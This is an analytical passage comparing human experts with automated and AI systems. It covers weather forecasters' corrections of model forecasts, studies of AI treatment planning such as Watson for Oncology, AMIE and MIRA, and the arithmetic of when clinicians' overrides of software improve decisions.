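Novak and colleagues also looked for the cases in which an expert's correction matters most, which averages can hide. The forecasters mostly adjusted the automated temperature by a degree or two, which improved the forecast by about 5%. Occasionally they changed it by 8 degrees Fahrenheit or more, and those changes were usually in the right direction and improved the forecast by about 15%. This looks like Meehl's broken leg, an unusual fact that justifies overruling the formula. However, the study compared the forecasters with an ordinary statistical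 forecast, not the best ensemble, so it doesn't show that they would have spotted anything the ensemble missed.

Other comparisons were less favourable to the forecasters. Baars, Mass and Albright, in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, note that a simple average of several models' statistical forecasts had already done particularly well against human forecasters in contests. In Baars and Mass's 2005 journal paper, such an average matched or beat National Weather Service forecasters at nearly all locations. The forecasters compared best on the first day ahead and when temperatures were far from normal.

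In 2001, the Canadian weather office for the Prairies handed its forecasts for three to five days ahead entirely to a program called SCRIBE. Its meteorologists complained, convinced that they could do better. The office offered to score anyone who wanted to try, but for more than three years nobody formally accepted. Then Dave Carlsen, who had the office's best forecasting record that year, spent ten weeks of autumn 2004 correcting SCRIBE's forecasts for five cities. Purcell and Carlsen report that he made 495 changes, of which 72% were improvements, and reduced SCRIBE's error by 4%.

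The office had also written a deliberately crude program to correct SCRIBE's known faults. For example, it never allowed a forecast of clear sky, and it raised the daytime high whenever the gap between day and night temperatures looked too small. The program used no meteorology, and it reduced the error by 9%.

Carlsen did well on cloud and daytime temperature, where SCRIBE had regular faults that a simple rule could also fix. On rain and snow, which the public cared about most, only 27 of his 75 changes were improvements. This was one man in one season, but SCRIBE was usually at its worst in that season, which should have helped him. If a hospital's decision support consistently recommends too high a dose for elderly patients, it is likewise sensible to correct the software once, so that doctors don't have to catch the error patient by patient.

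### AI weather models in 2025 and 2026

The older models calculate the weather from the equations of physics. AI models learn how the atmosphere tends to change from decades of past weather. They run in minutes, and the hurricane centre began using them in its daily work in June 2025.

In that first season, Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms 12 to 72 hours ahead better than the centre's experts. Across the same 135 two-day forecasts, Cangialosi and colleagues report an average error of 41.4 nautical miles for the model and 49.2 for the official forecast. Five days ahead, the experts were slightly better in the Atlantic but clearly worse in the eastern Pacific. By 6 September 2026, the model was beating the official track forecast and every other publicly available model across the Atlantic and Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues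 to blow away the competition* (2026).

This matters for doctors because the hurricane experts had the AI model's output among their guidance, though output from AI models did not always arrive in time in 2025. On short-range tracks they would have done better to copy the model, but they could hardly have known that in its first season. Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science and operations officer, is harder to excuse. He said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but his own centre's figures for 2025 tracks contradict him.

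The experts did better at predicting how strong a storm would become. Official forecasts of wind speed were about as good as DeepMind's in the Atlantic and somewhat better in the eastern Pacific. Forecasters were also better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, a jump of at least 30 knots in a day, which catches coastal towns unprepared. That comparison covers 2023 to 2025, so it could have included AI models only in its last season. For example, NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, reported that forecasters predicted Hurricane Melissa's rapid growth to Category 4 five days before it struck Jamaica in October 2025. DeepMind's model predicted Melissa's track as well as the forecasters did, or slightly better.

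Skill at one task is also weak evidence of skill at another. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European weather centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks better in 2025 than the centre's physics model, but had basically no skill at predicting intensity. A hospital that has tested software on diagnosing heart failure should not assume that the software can also choose the drugs.

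Hurricane specialists now mostly choose among models and blend them. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, explained why in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). He said single models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's current structure. People can't plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours, but software can blend models too, and since 2026 DeepMind's model has been part of some of the centre's automatic blends. Forecasters' access to live data gives them the same advantage as a doctor who has examined the patient, and in both cases the advantage lasts only until someone gives the model those data.

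Researchers have disagreed about whether AI models fail on record-breaking weather, when a failure would do most harm. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated how often records would fall and by how much, particularly for heat. In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that this comparison was unfair. Most of the AI models in it gave a single prediction, and their developers had trained them to minimise the squared error. The prediction that does this is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If there is a 90% chance of 30 degrees and a 10% chance of 40, such a model predicts 31, and its forecast doesn't show that 40 is possible.

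Wessel and colleagues tested AI models that produce a range of possible outcomes, and compared them with the European centre's physics-based ensemble. For land temperatures in 2022, between 39% and 45% of record highs were hotter than anything in the physics ensemble. For the two AI models, the figures were 9% to 17% and 11% to 21%. The AI models' probabilities for records were also well calibrated, whereas records occurred about one and a half times as often as the physics ensemble implied. One year of heat data can't show how well AI predicts storms or floods, but the evidence no longer supports a general rule that AI fails on extremes. For treatment planning, the more useful point may be that an average can hide unlikely outcomes. Software that predicts a single figure, such as 14 months of survival, can hide a small chance of early death from the drug, and a patient may care about that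 chance more than about the average.

### Snellman's warning

In October 1977, Leonard Snellman, who headed scientific services for the National Weather Service's western region, described a "meteorological cancer". He wrote that more and more forecasters were coming to work, accepting the computer guidance, putting it into words and going home without using any knowledge of meteorology.

Snellman (1977), in *Operational forecasting using automated guidance*, told a conference in January of that year that it was right to use automation to the greatest advantage, but he objected to how some senior staff wanted forecasters to use it. He argued that if people no longer contributed anything significant, forecasting would stop being a satisfying career and the public would get a worse service than the science allowed.

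Passing on guidance without examining it is sometimes acceptable. In the Canadian test, the meteorologist who left SCRIBE's rain forecasts alone would have served the public better than the one who worked hard on them. The danger is that one day the guidance will fail badly and nobody in the office will be able to tell. Novak and colleagues cite the meteorologist Lance Bosart, who expected that as automation spread, forecasters would gradually lose the ability to recognise such days.

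A popular answer has been to let people supervise. In *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, Stuart, Market and colleagues summarised a 2004 forum of up to 200 meteorologists. One proposal was that forecasters should work like airline pilots, managing a system that runs itself, stepping in at critical moments and taking over completely if the computers failed. This plan relies on people's skill in the hardest situations but removes the routine work through which they acquired it. Participants also thought that forecasters would increasingly become communicators who help others use a forecast, and that this would bring the biggest gains.

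Forecasters have fared better since then than Snellman feared. At the Weather Prediction Center, their lead over the European model in predicting heavy rain nearly doubled between 2008 and 2012, while they were using that model every day. Novak and colleagues credit a policy of starting from the best available guidance and changing it only when confidence is high. The hurricane centre's results on rapid intensification are similarly encouraging. But both centres are national institutions full of specialists who see their scores. Their results don't show what happens to a lone forecaster on a night shift, or to a general practitioner. We need evidence from doctors to know whether they lose skill in this way.

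Weather forecasters still aren't sure what their job is. In *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (2022), Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues asked whether editing an automated forecast counts as forecasting. They could imagine a future in which people only develop the algorithms, check the results and deal with users, but their consensus was that people would stay more involved, especially in communication. Nearly all of them were meteorologists, so they had a stake in the answer.

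### Where the analogy fails

A forecast of rain has no effect on the rain, but a doctor who predicts that a patient will get worse usually treats the patient, which hides what would have happened without treatment. Suppose a doctor expects 80 of 100 patients to deteriorate, gives all of them a drug, and 20 deteriorate. She may have been right, and the drug prevented the other 60 from deteriorating, or only 20 were ever going to deteriorate and the drug did nothing. Her records look the same in both cases, so she cannot learn which is true from experience, however much she has.

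Doctors can in principle learn to diagnose with a weather forecaster's calibration, because whether a patient has pneumonia today doesn't depend on what the doctor prescribes. Predicting how a drug will change a patient's outcome is harder to check, because a doctor sees what happens either with the drug or without it, but not both. Randomised trials supply the missing comparison for groups of patients, whereas meteorologists can judge a forecast without such a trial.

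Doctors also have much less data to learn from than forecasters do. Weather stations record the temperature whether or not the forecast was right, but a hospital often finds out what was wrong with a patient only if the symptoms worried a doctor enough to order a test. Weather models learn from decades of observations covering the whole globe, while a doctor treating a rare disease may find only a few dozen comparable patients. Forecasters have too few examples of some situations too. Automatic correction works best on errors that recur, as Novak and colleagues note, and struggles with unusual situations that have few precedents. Such situations may make up a much larger share of medicine.

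A forecaster who says there is a 30% chance of rain doesn't decide who should carry an umbrella, and two people with different plans and coats can sensibly decide differently. Novak and colleagues distinguish a forecast's quality, how well it matches what happens, from its value, how much it benefits people who act on it. They measured only quality. Stuart, Market and colleagues observed that many users act at specific thresholds of their own. They also asked whether forecasters who give probabilities instead of a definite forecast lose some of their standing as leaders and decision makers. Doctors who tell patients they are 30% sure may also worry about losing standing.

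### Forecaster, user or both?

A doctor who estimates the chance of a clot is doing a forecaster's job, but when she recommends a drug and signs the order, her job is closer to that of a county official deciding whether to evacuate the area before a hurricane. The official has to weigh the risk of the storm against the cost and danger of moving thousands of people. The patient, like a coastal resident, lives with the result, but unlike most residents under an evacuation order, the patient has a clear right to refuse.

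A county official can make a good decision about evacuation without predicting hurricanes better than the hurricane centre, but she needs to know how far she can trust the forecast, what an evacuation would cost and which nursing homes have no bus. If software comes to predict patients' outcomes better than doctors do, a doctor could make good decisions in the same way. The comparison is weak because people expect a doctor, unlike a county official, to notice when a prediction leaves something out, and she may be the only person in a position to notice what is missing about the patient.

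Because doctors choose the treatment as well as estimating the probability, they face a temptation that most forecasters don't. A doctor who has already decided to treat can raise her estimate until it justifies the treatment, without realising it. She could guard against this by writing the probability down before choosing the treatment, which would also let someone check her estimate, perhaps for the first time.

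## Can AI plan treatment as well as a doctor?

It is hard to find out whether a patient got the best treatment, so for years researchers checked only whether software recommended the same treatment as doctors. More recently, they have had specialists grade plans by doctors and by software, and the software has usually scored higher. How much those scores mean depends on where the facts of each case came from and what the graders rewarded.

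### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology was IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments. Hospitals in India, Thailand and China compared its recommendations with those of their tumour boards, panels of specialists who discuss difficult cases. At Manipal Hospitals in India, Watson's recommendations agreed with the board's in 93% of breast cancer cases. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, called the figure impressive but asked how to interpret such research.

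*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists rates of agreement between Watson and doctors ranging from 56% for cervical cancer in Thailand to 96.9% for lung cancer in China. Regional guidelines often explained the disagreements in Thailand, and cost was the main reason in China. If a patient can't afford the drug Watson recommends, a doctor who prescribes a cheaper one hasn't made a mistake, and the disagreement reveals little about Watson's medical knowledge.

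Researchers also defined agreement generously. Watson sorted treatments into categories that included "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if the doctors' choice was in either of the first two categories. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* found 66.9% agreement among 175 patients, but only 44% of the doctors' choices were in the "recommended" category, and 20% were in the "not recommended" category. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reported 91% agreement for the same kind of cancer at a Shanghai hospital.

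Even with a strict definition, agreement with doctors does not measure accuracy. Suppose each of 100 patients has two possible treatments, one better than the other, and a tumour board picks the better one for 80 of them. Software that agrees with the board on 90 patients could be right about 90 if the board was wrong in all ten disagreements, or about only 70 if the board was right in all ten. Software that never made a mistake would agree with the board on only 80 patients, so it would look worse than software that copied most of the board's errors.

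The doctors' opinions also changed. IBM reported that Watson's recommendations matched 73% of the decisions Manipal's board had made two years earlier. After the board reviewed the old cases in light of newer research, IBM reported 90% agreement in a double-blind study. If specialists can change their minds about the right treatment within two years, their first decisions were a poor standard for judging Watson.

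### Radiotherapy plans for real patients

A better test is to give doctors both plans and hide who made them, as the MYCIN researchers did in the 1970s. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test for prostate cancer at a hospital in Toronto. The researchers' software searched the records of 99 earlier patients for those most like the new patient and inferred a radiation plan from theirs. A radiation therapist also made a plan in the usual way. The treating oncologists then chose between the two without knowing which was which.

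The first 50 patients had already been treated, so the oncologists' choice of plan could not affect their care. The oncologists preferred the software's plan 83% of the time. The next 50 patients were about to start treatment and would receive whichever plan the oncologist picked. For them, the oncologists preferred the software's plan 61% of the time, although they still considered 86% of its plans acceptable, compared with 92% in the first group.

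Distrust of machines can't easily explain the fall, because the oncologists didn't know which plan came from the machine. In *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), the hospital group UHN's own account, Thomas Purdie, one of the researchers, suggested that doctors may judge differently when they feel a patient's care is at stake. Perhaps they examined the plans more closely. The two groups were also made up of different men, though with similar disease. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason to be careful with studies that grade plans no patient will receive, which include most tests of language models.

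Doctors still preferred the software's plans more often than not. The software also cut the median planning time from 118 hours to 47, and the hospital later used it for most of its prostate cancer patients. Building it took about six months, but getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. Two of the researchers receive royalties from a company in connection with this technology. The study measured which plan doctors preferred, but not whether the men did better.

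### 89% against 34%

Unlike radiotherapy software, which plans one kind of treatment, a language model can attempt almost any kind. The best-known comparison with doctors is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026), which tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model long since superseded by newer ones. The model read five written cases based on real patients and answered questions about what to do next. Two physicians marked its answers with a scoring sheet that 25 experts had helped to develop. The model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using their ordinary reference sources.

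The doctors' scores came from an earlier trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, in which 92 practising physicians worked on the cases between November 2023 and April 2024. Half of them could also use GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and that half had a median score of 41%. GPT-4 alone scored 42%. An early version of the *Science* paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reported 86% for o1-preview instead of 89%. A difference of a few points means little with only five cases, but the 55-point gap between o1-preview and the doctors without GPT-4 is large enough to need an explanation.

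A critic who writes as allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, thinks the scoring sheet explains much of it. One question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for useless or wrong tests. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. A doctor who named the six tests most likely to find the cause, at a point each, would get 6 out of 19, or 32%. A program that listed 17 items would get 89%, even if most of them would only add expense and delay.

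This criticism is persuasive, but it can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 isn't terse either, and it scored less than half as much as o1-preview on the same cases. The sheet also gave no points for clinically wrong choices on an antibiotics question. But allenlimd points out that different graders marked the two models' answers, so some of the difference between the models could come from the graders. It seems likely that o1-preview was better than the doctors at these cases, but by less than the scores suggest.

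Brodeur himself said that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests that could do more harm than good (Angelo, 2026, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*). For example, a false alarm can lead to a biopsy, which can cause bleeding. A scoring sheet that only adds points doesn't deduct any for unnecessary tests.

The *Science* paper also included 76 real emergency patients, and newspapers gave them a lot of attention. This part of the study provides no evidence about treatment, because the task was to list possible diagnoses as a second opinion. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, distinguished that task from managing patients.

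### An online clinic

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied treatment decisions for real patients in 461 visits to an American online clinic in June and July 2024. The patients had complaints such as coughs, sore eyes and urinary infections. The clinic's software combined several machine-learning models, trained on earlier visits, with rules based on guidelines; it was not a large language model. Each patient answered about 25 questions in a chat, and the software suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video and decided what to do.

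Four experienced physicians graded the decisions, with at least two grading each reviewed case. They rated the software's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions in 67.1%. They considered 2.8% of the software's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful. The software and the treating physicians received the same grade in about two thirds of visits.

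The software tended to do better at ordering the right tests and following guidelines. For example, physicians sometimes prescribed antibiotics for viral infections. The physicians did better when patients changed their story between the chat and the video call, and they sent fewer people to an emergency department unnecessarily. The software's lead varied by type of complaint. Urinary complaints made up a fifth of the visits but about two thirds of its net advantage. For vaginal symptoms, neither did better than the other.

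Several features of the study may have made the software look better than it is. The graders knew which recommendations came from the software. K Health, which makes it, paid for the study, and K Health employees helped with the grading. The researchers also chose complaints for which the software had already proved accurate. Even so, in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, it gave no full recommendation because it couldn't determine with enough confidence whether the patient needed emergency care, so a physician had to handle those visits without it.

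Doctors in the comparison group could read the software's advice if they scrolled down to it, and nobody knows how many did. So the study doesn't show how the software compares with doctors who never saw its advice.

### AMIE and MIRA

In June 2026, *Nature* published tests of two language-model systems that question a patient and then plan treatment. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu et al., 2026) compared one of them, Google's research system AMIE, with 21 primary care doctors from Canada and India on 100 invented cases. Actors played the patients by text chat, and each case lasted three visits. Three specialists graded every plan without knowing who had written it. At the first visit, they rated AMIE's treatments appropriate in 87% of cases and the doctors' in 66%. By the third visit, the figures were 94% and 71%.

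AMIE's largest lead was in precision. Graders found its treatment recommendations precise enough in 96% of first visits, compared with 62% for the doctors. AMIE named the drug, the dose and how long to take it. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics, said in The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* that many of the reported advantages reflected precise and complete plans more than clear differences in clinical correctness. The doctors in the study also lacked the electronic order forms that often fill in a standard dose and the pharmacists who check prescriptions, so their plans might have been somewhat more precise in a real clinic.

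The cases also followed British guidelines, which the doctors could consult but may not have used in their daily work. But the "visits" were only a day or two apart, so the doctors had less time to forget each case than they would with real patients.

In a separate test about medicines, with reference material available, AMIE answered 57.9% of the harder questions correctly and doctors answered 47.8%. Even allowing for the questions' difficulty, neither score would justify letting AMIE or doctors prescribe without a pharmacist.

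The second system, MIRA, comes from researchers in Dresden and Heidelberg. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 574 real emergency cases from a database of hospital records. A second AI program played the patient and answered only from the recorded history. MIRA had to ask questions, order tests and read the results before it could prescribe drugs, request operations or admit anyone. Four board-certified physicians did the same job for 311 of the cases, using the same interface.

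MIRA requested 53.5% of the procedures the hospital carried out, while the physicians requested 38.3%. MIRA's prescriptions also followed guidelines more often than the physicians' did, by an average of 35 percentage points. Software did some of this scoring, and the researchers compared its judgements with a physician's.

The physicians' 38.3% is surprisingly low, since the doctors who treated these patients had by definition carried out all the procedures. According to the supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, some of what the original doctors knew may never have reached the record. The physicians in the test also requested only 28.3% of the blood tests the hospital had run, compared with 51.1% for MIRA. The comparison was fair in the sense that both sides worked under the same restrictions, but a doctor in a real emergency department doesn't have those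 restrictions and would probably do better.

Ferber and colleagues also had a physician check MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients, and the physician found no severe drug interactions or unsafe opioid prescriptions. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if MIRA made a dangerous error for one patient in 100, a sample of 56 would more likely than not contain none.

In another test, on 40 patients with a pulmonary embolism, MIRA admitted all 20 who needed a hospital bed and 6 of the 20 who could safely go home. Its plan for the woman with chest pain would therefore err on the side of caution.

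Both systems ran on models that are now out of date. AMIE used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and MIRA used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. When Google's researchers tried AMIE's framework with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it added little or nothing because the model could do most of the task without it. Current models would probably score higher than AMIE did on the same cases. Liévin and colleagues nevertheless wrote that AMIE was not ready for clinical care.

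### The objection about curated cases

Many doctors discount AI's high scores because the software is usually tested on curated cases, which an expert has selected, checked and written up beforehand. A reader commenting on a post by the physician Vinay Prasad argues that these cases are complete, consistent and true because a person has already made them so. The commenter describes a real record in which a patient appeared to be both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening, a contradiction that someone has to resolve before planning treatment.

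Brodeur and colleagues concede that curated cases may overstate how well AI would do with messier data. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, a senior author of their paper, told Narang (2026) that language models are very good at integrating information a physician has curated and at collecting information from a patient in conversation. He thinks they are not at all good at the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient, noticing hesitation in a voice and calling other people.

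The objection applies fully to the five cases in *Science*. It also applies to AMIE's cases because the researchers constructed them to have definite answers, although AMIE had to ask questions to get the facts. It is much weaker against the online clinic, where the software interviewed real patients and still received higher grades than the physicians. The better criticism of that result is that the software answered only when it was confident.

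In 2024, Hager and colleagues tested language models on 2,400 real hospital cases and made them request the information they needed. These early models did poorly, and Ferber and colleagues report that the study concluded models were not yet reliable enough to manage complex cases on their own. Two years later, MIRA did better on cases from the same database, especially at treatment. So language models no longer always fail when they have to gather the facts themselves, at least for the eight conditions MIRA was tested on.

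MIRA's task was still simpler than real emergency care. Its simulated patient gave answers that matched the record about 99% of the time, whereas real patients forget things, contradict themselves and sometimes lie. MIRA therefore rarely had to work out whether the information it found was true. The researchers also removed a few cases in which the record lacked essential evidence.

Bean and colleagues identified a different weakness in 2026. Laypeople in their study consulted a language model about medical cases but described the cases to it badly. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who argue in a *JAMA* essay that AI will make many medical decisions better than most doctors, reply that the failure was the laypeople's, not the AI's.

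That is a good reply to anyone who cites the study as proof that models reason badly about medicine, but it is a weaker defence of letting patients rely on AI alone, because the patient is then the intermediary. A frightened man may not mention that his pain spreads to his jaw, but a good doctor will ask. Software can ask too, as the online clinic's program did with its 25 questions, so this failure may be easier to fix than poor reasoning. AMIE also interviewed its patients, but they were actors with a script.

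Evidence from real patients would help settle this. The commenter on Prasad's post cites a study in which AMIE talked to a hundred patients while a physician supervised, but gives a single percentage without explaining what it measured, so it can't be compared with the specialists' grades for AMIE's treatment plans.

### Why plans are hard to grade

Even without curation, it would still be hard to decide what counts as a good plan. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gives the example of a hospital patient whose scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the lung. An immediate biopsy might be best if the patient is unlikely to come back. If the health system can reliably arrange follow-up, the biopsy can wait until after discharge, and a patient reluctant to have an invasive procedure might have another scan first. Because the right plan for the same lump depends on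 the patient and the health system, an answer key with one correct plan would mark good decisions wrong.

In an article that NDTV republished, Andrew Parsons, a physician who studies how doctors make treatment decisions, describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy and can't bear to live with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, which is a more immediate threat to him than the cancer, so his doctor recommends monitoring. In a study of more than 82,000 men with early prostate cancer, fewer than 3 in 100 died of it within 15 years, whether they chose treatment or monitoring, though it spread about twice as often in those who chose monitoring. Parsons thinks doctors have an advantage over software in such cases because they know the patient. His example shows that a grader who sees only the biopsy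 can't tell which plan is right, but it doesn't test whether doctors have that advantage, since software could also ask each man what he fears most.

Graders also disagree with one another. In the online clinic study, the software and the physician made different decisions in 199 visits, and the comparison between them depends on how those visits were graded. In 114 of them, the first two graders disagreed enough to need a third.

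Researchers therefore use stand-ins for benefit, such as agreement with a guideline, with experts or with what a hospital did. A good decision can score badly on any of these. The woman with chest pain who dreads bleeding had a treatment threshold of 60%, so withholding the anticoagulant is right for her at a 30% chance of a clot. A grader who applies a guideline written for the average patient might mark that as an error. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do. Some of those departures are sensible and others are bad habits, but both lower a score based on following guidelines.

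This distorts the results more for some illnesses than for others. When a physician prescribes antibiotics for a viral infection, the guideline is almost certainly right and the software deserves its higher grade. For the two men with prostate cancer, both plans are reasonable under any guideline that offers them, so software could get full marks while recommending the wrong plan to each man. Only trials that follow patients can show whether higher grades lead to better health, and those trials would also have to measure what the patients cared about.

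## Does a doctor's power to override make decisions better or worse?

An override is a clinician's decision to reject or change what the software recommends. Suppose software recommends the right treatment for 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor has to approve each plan. The doctor corrects 6 of the software's 10 errors but also replaces 8 of its 90 correct recommendations with wrong ones. The final plans are right for 90 + 6 − 8 = 88 patients, two fewer than with the software alone.

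### When overriding helps

Let *a* be the software's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *s* the share of its correct recommendations that she spoils. The accuracy of the doctor and the software together is

*a* − *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

This is higher than *a* only if she corrects more recommendations than she spoils, so that (1 − *a*) × *c* is greater than *a* × *s*. Dividing both sides by *s* and by (1 − *a*) gives the condition

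*c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

A doctor's overrides reduce errors only if the share of the software's errors she corrects, divided by the share of its correct recommendations she spoils, exceeds the software's ratio of right to wrong recommendations. When the software is right 90% of the time, that threshold is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A doctor who corrects 60% of the errors and spoils 8 in 90 correct recommendations, or about 8.9%, has a ratio of only 6.75, so her overrides add errors overall. When the software is right 98% of the time, her ratio has to exceed 49.

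A doctor with fixed habits therefore improves decisions when the software is weak and worsens them when it is strong. If the software is right for 80 patients in 100, her overrides would raise the number treated correctly to about 85. If it is right for 98, they would lower the number to between 90 and 91. So an 18-point improvement in the software would improve her patients' treatment by less than 6 points. Real doctors would probably come to trust the better software more, but its few remaining errors might also be harder to spot.

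Whether a doctor's overrides improve decisions doesn't depend on how accurate she is without the software. A doctor who would get only 70 patients right by herself can still improve on software that gets 90 right, if she overrides it only when she knows a decisive fact that it lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

Frequent overriding is a bad sign when the software is accurate. Kappen and colleagues described a nausea tool whose advice doctors departed from in 34% of their patients. If such a tool were right for 90 patients in 100, at most 10 of the 34 departures could correct a mistake, and at least 24 would replace a right answer with a wrong one, unless more than one answer was acceptable.

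The condition also treats all errors as equally harmful. If each of the six corrections prevents a fatal drug interaction and each of the eight mistakes replaces the best antibiotic with the second best, the doctor should keep her power to override even though her overrides lower the accuracy score.

### Better than either alone?

Complementarity means that a human with AI does better than either the human or the AI alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) calls the expectation of complementarity the "fundamental theorem" of informatics. It adds that recent results contradict this theorem, since on complex reasoning tasks AI alone has beaten doctors who had access to the same AI.

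The largest test of the idea is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

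The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision, much like a doctor who has to sign off a treatment plan.

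One group of researchers tested the same kind of set-up on several tasks. In two of them, the AI was right 73% of the time, so overriding could help only if *c*/*s* exceeded 73/27, or about 2.7. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising the AI's mistakes. If so, a doctor's overrides are most useful on tasks she already does well without the software.

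Many of the participants were students or people doing small online jobs, and much of the AI is now old. Most experiments asked people to choose from a fixed list. In the few that asked them to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, although that could be chance. Drafting a treatment plan for a patient with four illnesses may be more like those creative tasks than like sorting hotel reviews.

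Studies of clinicians suggest the same, however. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

There is much less evidence on large language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched the literature up to June 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Only two could be pooled for combined scores on diagnosis and management. In those two, doctors using a model scored about 5 percentage points higher than doctors without one, but the plausible range for a new study ran from 32 points lower to 41 points higher. In studies that also tested the model alone, doctors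 using the model did not always do better than the model alone.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, by Goh and colleagues, is the most relevant trial for treatment planning and the source of the doctors' scores on the five management cases in the last section. Doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it but no measurably better than GPT-4 alone. The researchers had only 25 answers from GPT-4 alone, and the true difference could have been anywhere from 7 points in favour of doctors with GPT-4 to 9 points in favour of the model alone.

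Part of the doctors' gain came from writing more, since longer answers tended to score higher. After Goh and colleagues adjusted for length, the advantage of having GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. The doctors who had it also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and some of the benefit may have come just from the extra time to think. Their plans were not visibly safer, as graders judged that 7.7% of the answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it could cause severe harm.

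In an earlier trial on diagnosis by the same group, 50 doctors had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. The doctors may have gained so little from GPT-4 because they wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

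### When the software is the weaker judge

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines a treatment decision in which the software made more mistakes than the doctors. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers' software looked up similar past patients and recommended the combination with the lowest death rate among them.

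In the records of 6,928 patients, the software's recommendations appeared better overall than the original doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared in some groups of complicated patients, such as those with abnormal results in many organ systems. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care doctors up to six difficult cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five specialists had already rated every option without seeing the software's advice.

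Doctors without advice chose one of the best-rated treatments 47.1% of the time. Doctors who saw a single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance. They did this well even though always following the recommendation would have led to a best-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time.

They managed it partly by adapting poor recommendations, often choosing a neighbouring treatment, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different dose of vasopressors. Neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be among the best than those further away. A few doctors wrote that the advice had made them think harder, and one said it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision.

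Bad advice did influence the doctors, though. They chose the exact treatment the software recommended in 26.8% of decisions when they saw the recommendation and 8.0% when they didn't, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. Sivaraman and colleagues also chose cases that were difficult for the software, so the results are weak evidence about routine sepsis, where a doctor who changes a good recommendation might make it worse.

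### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

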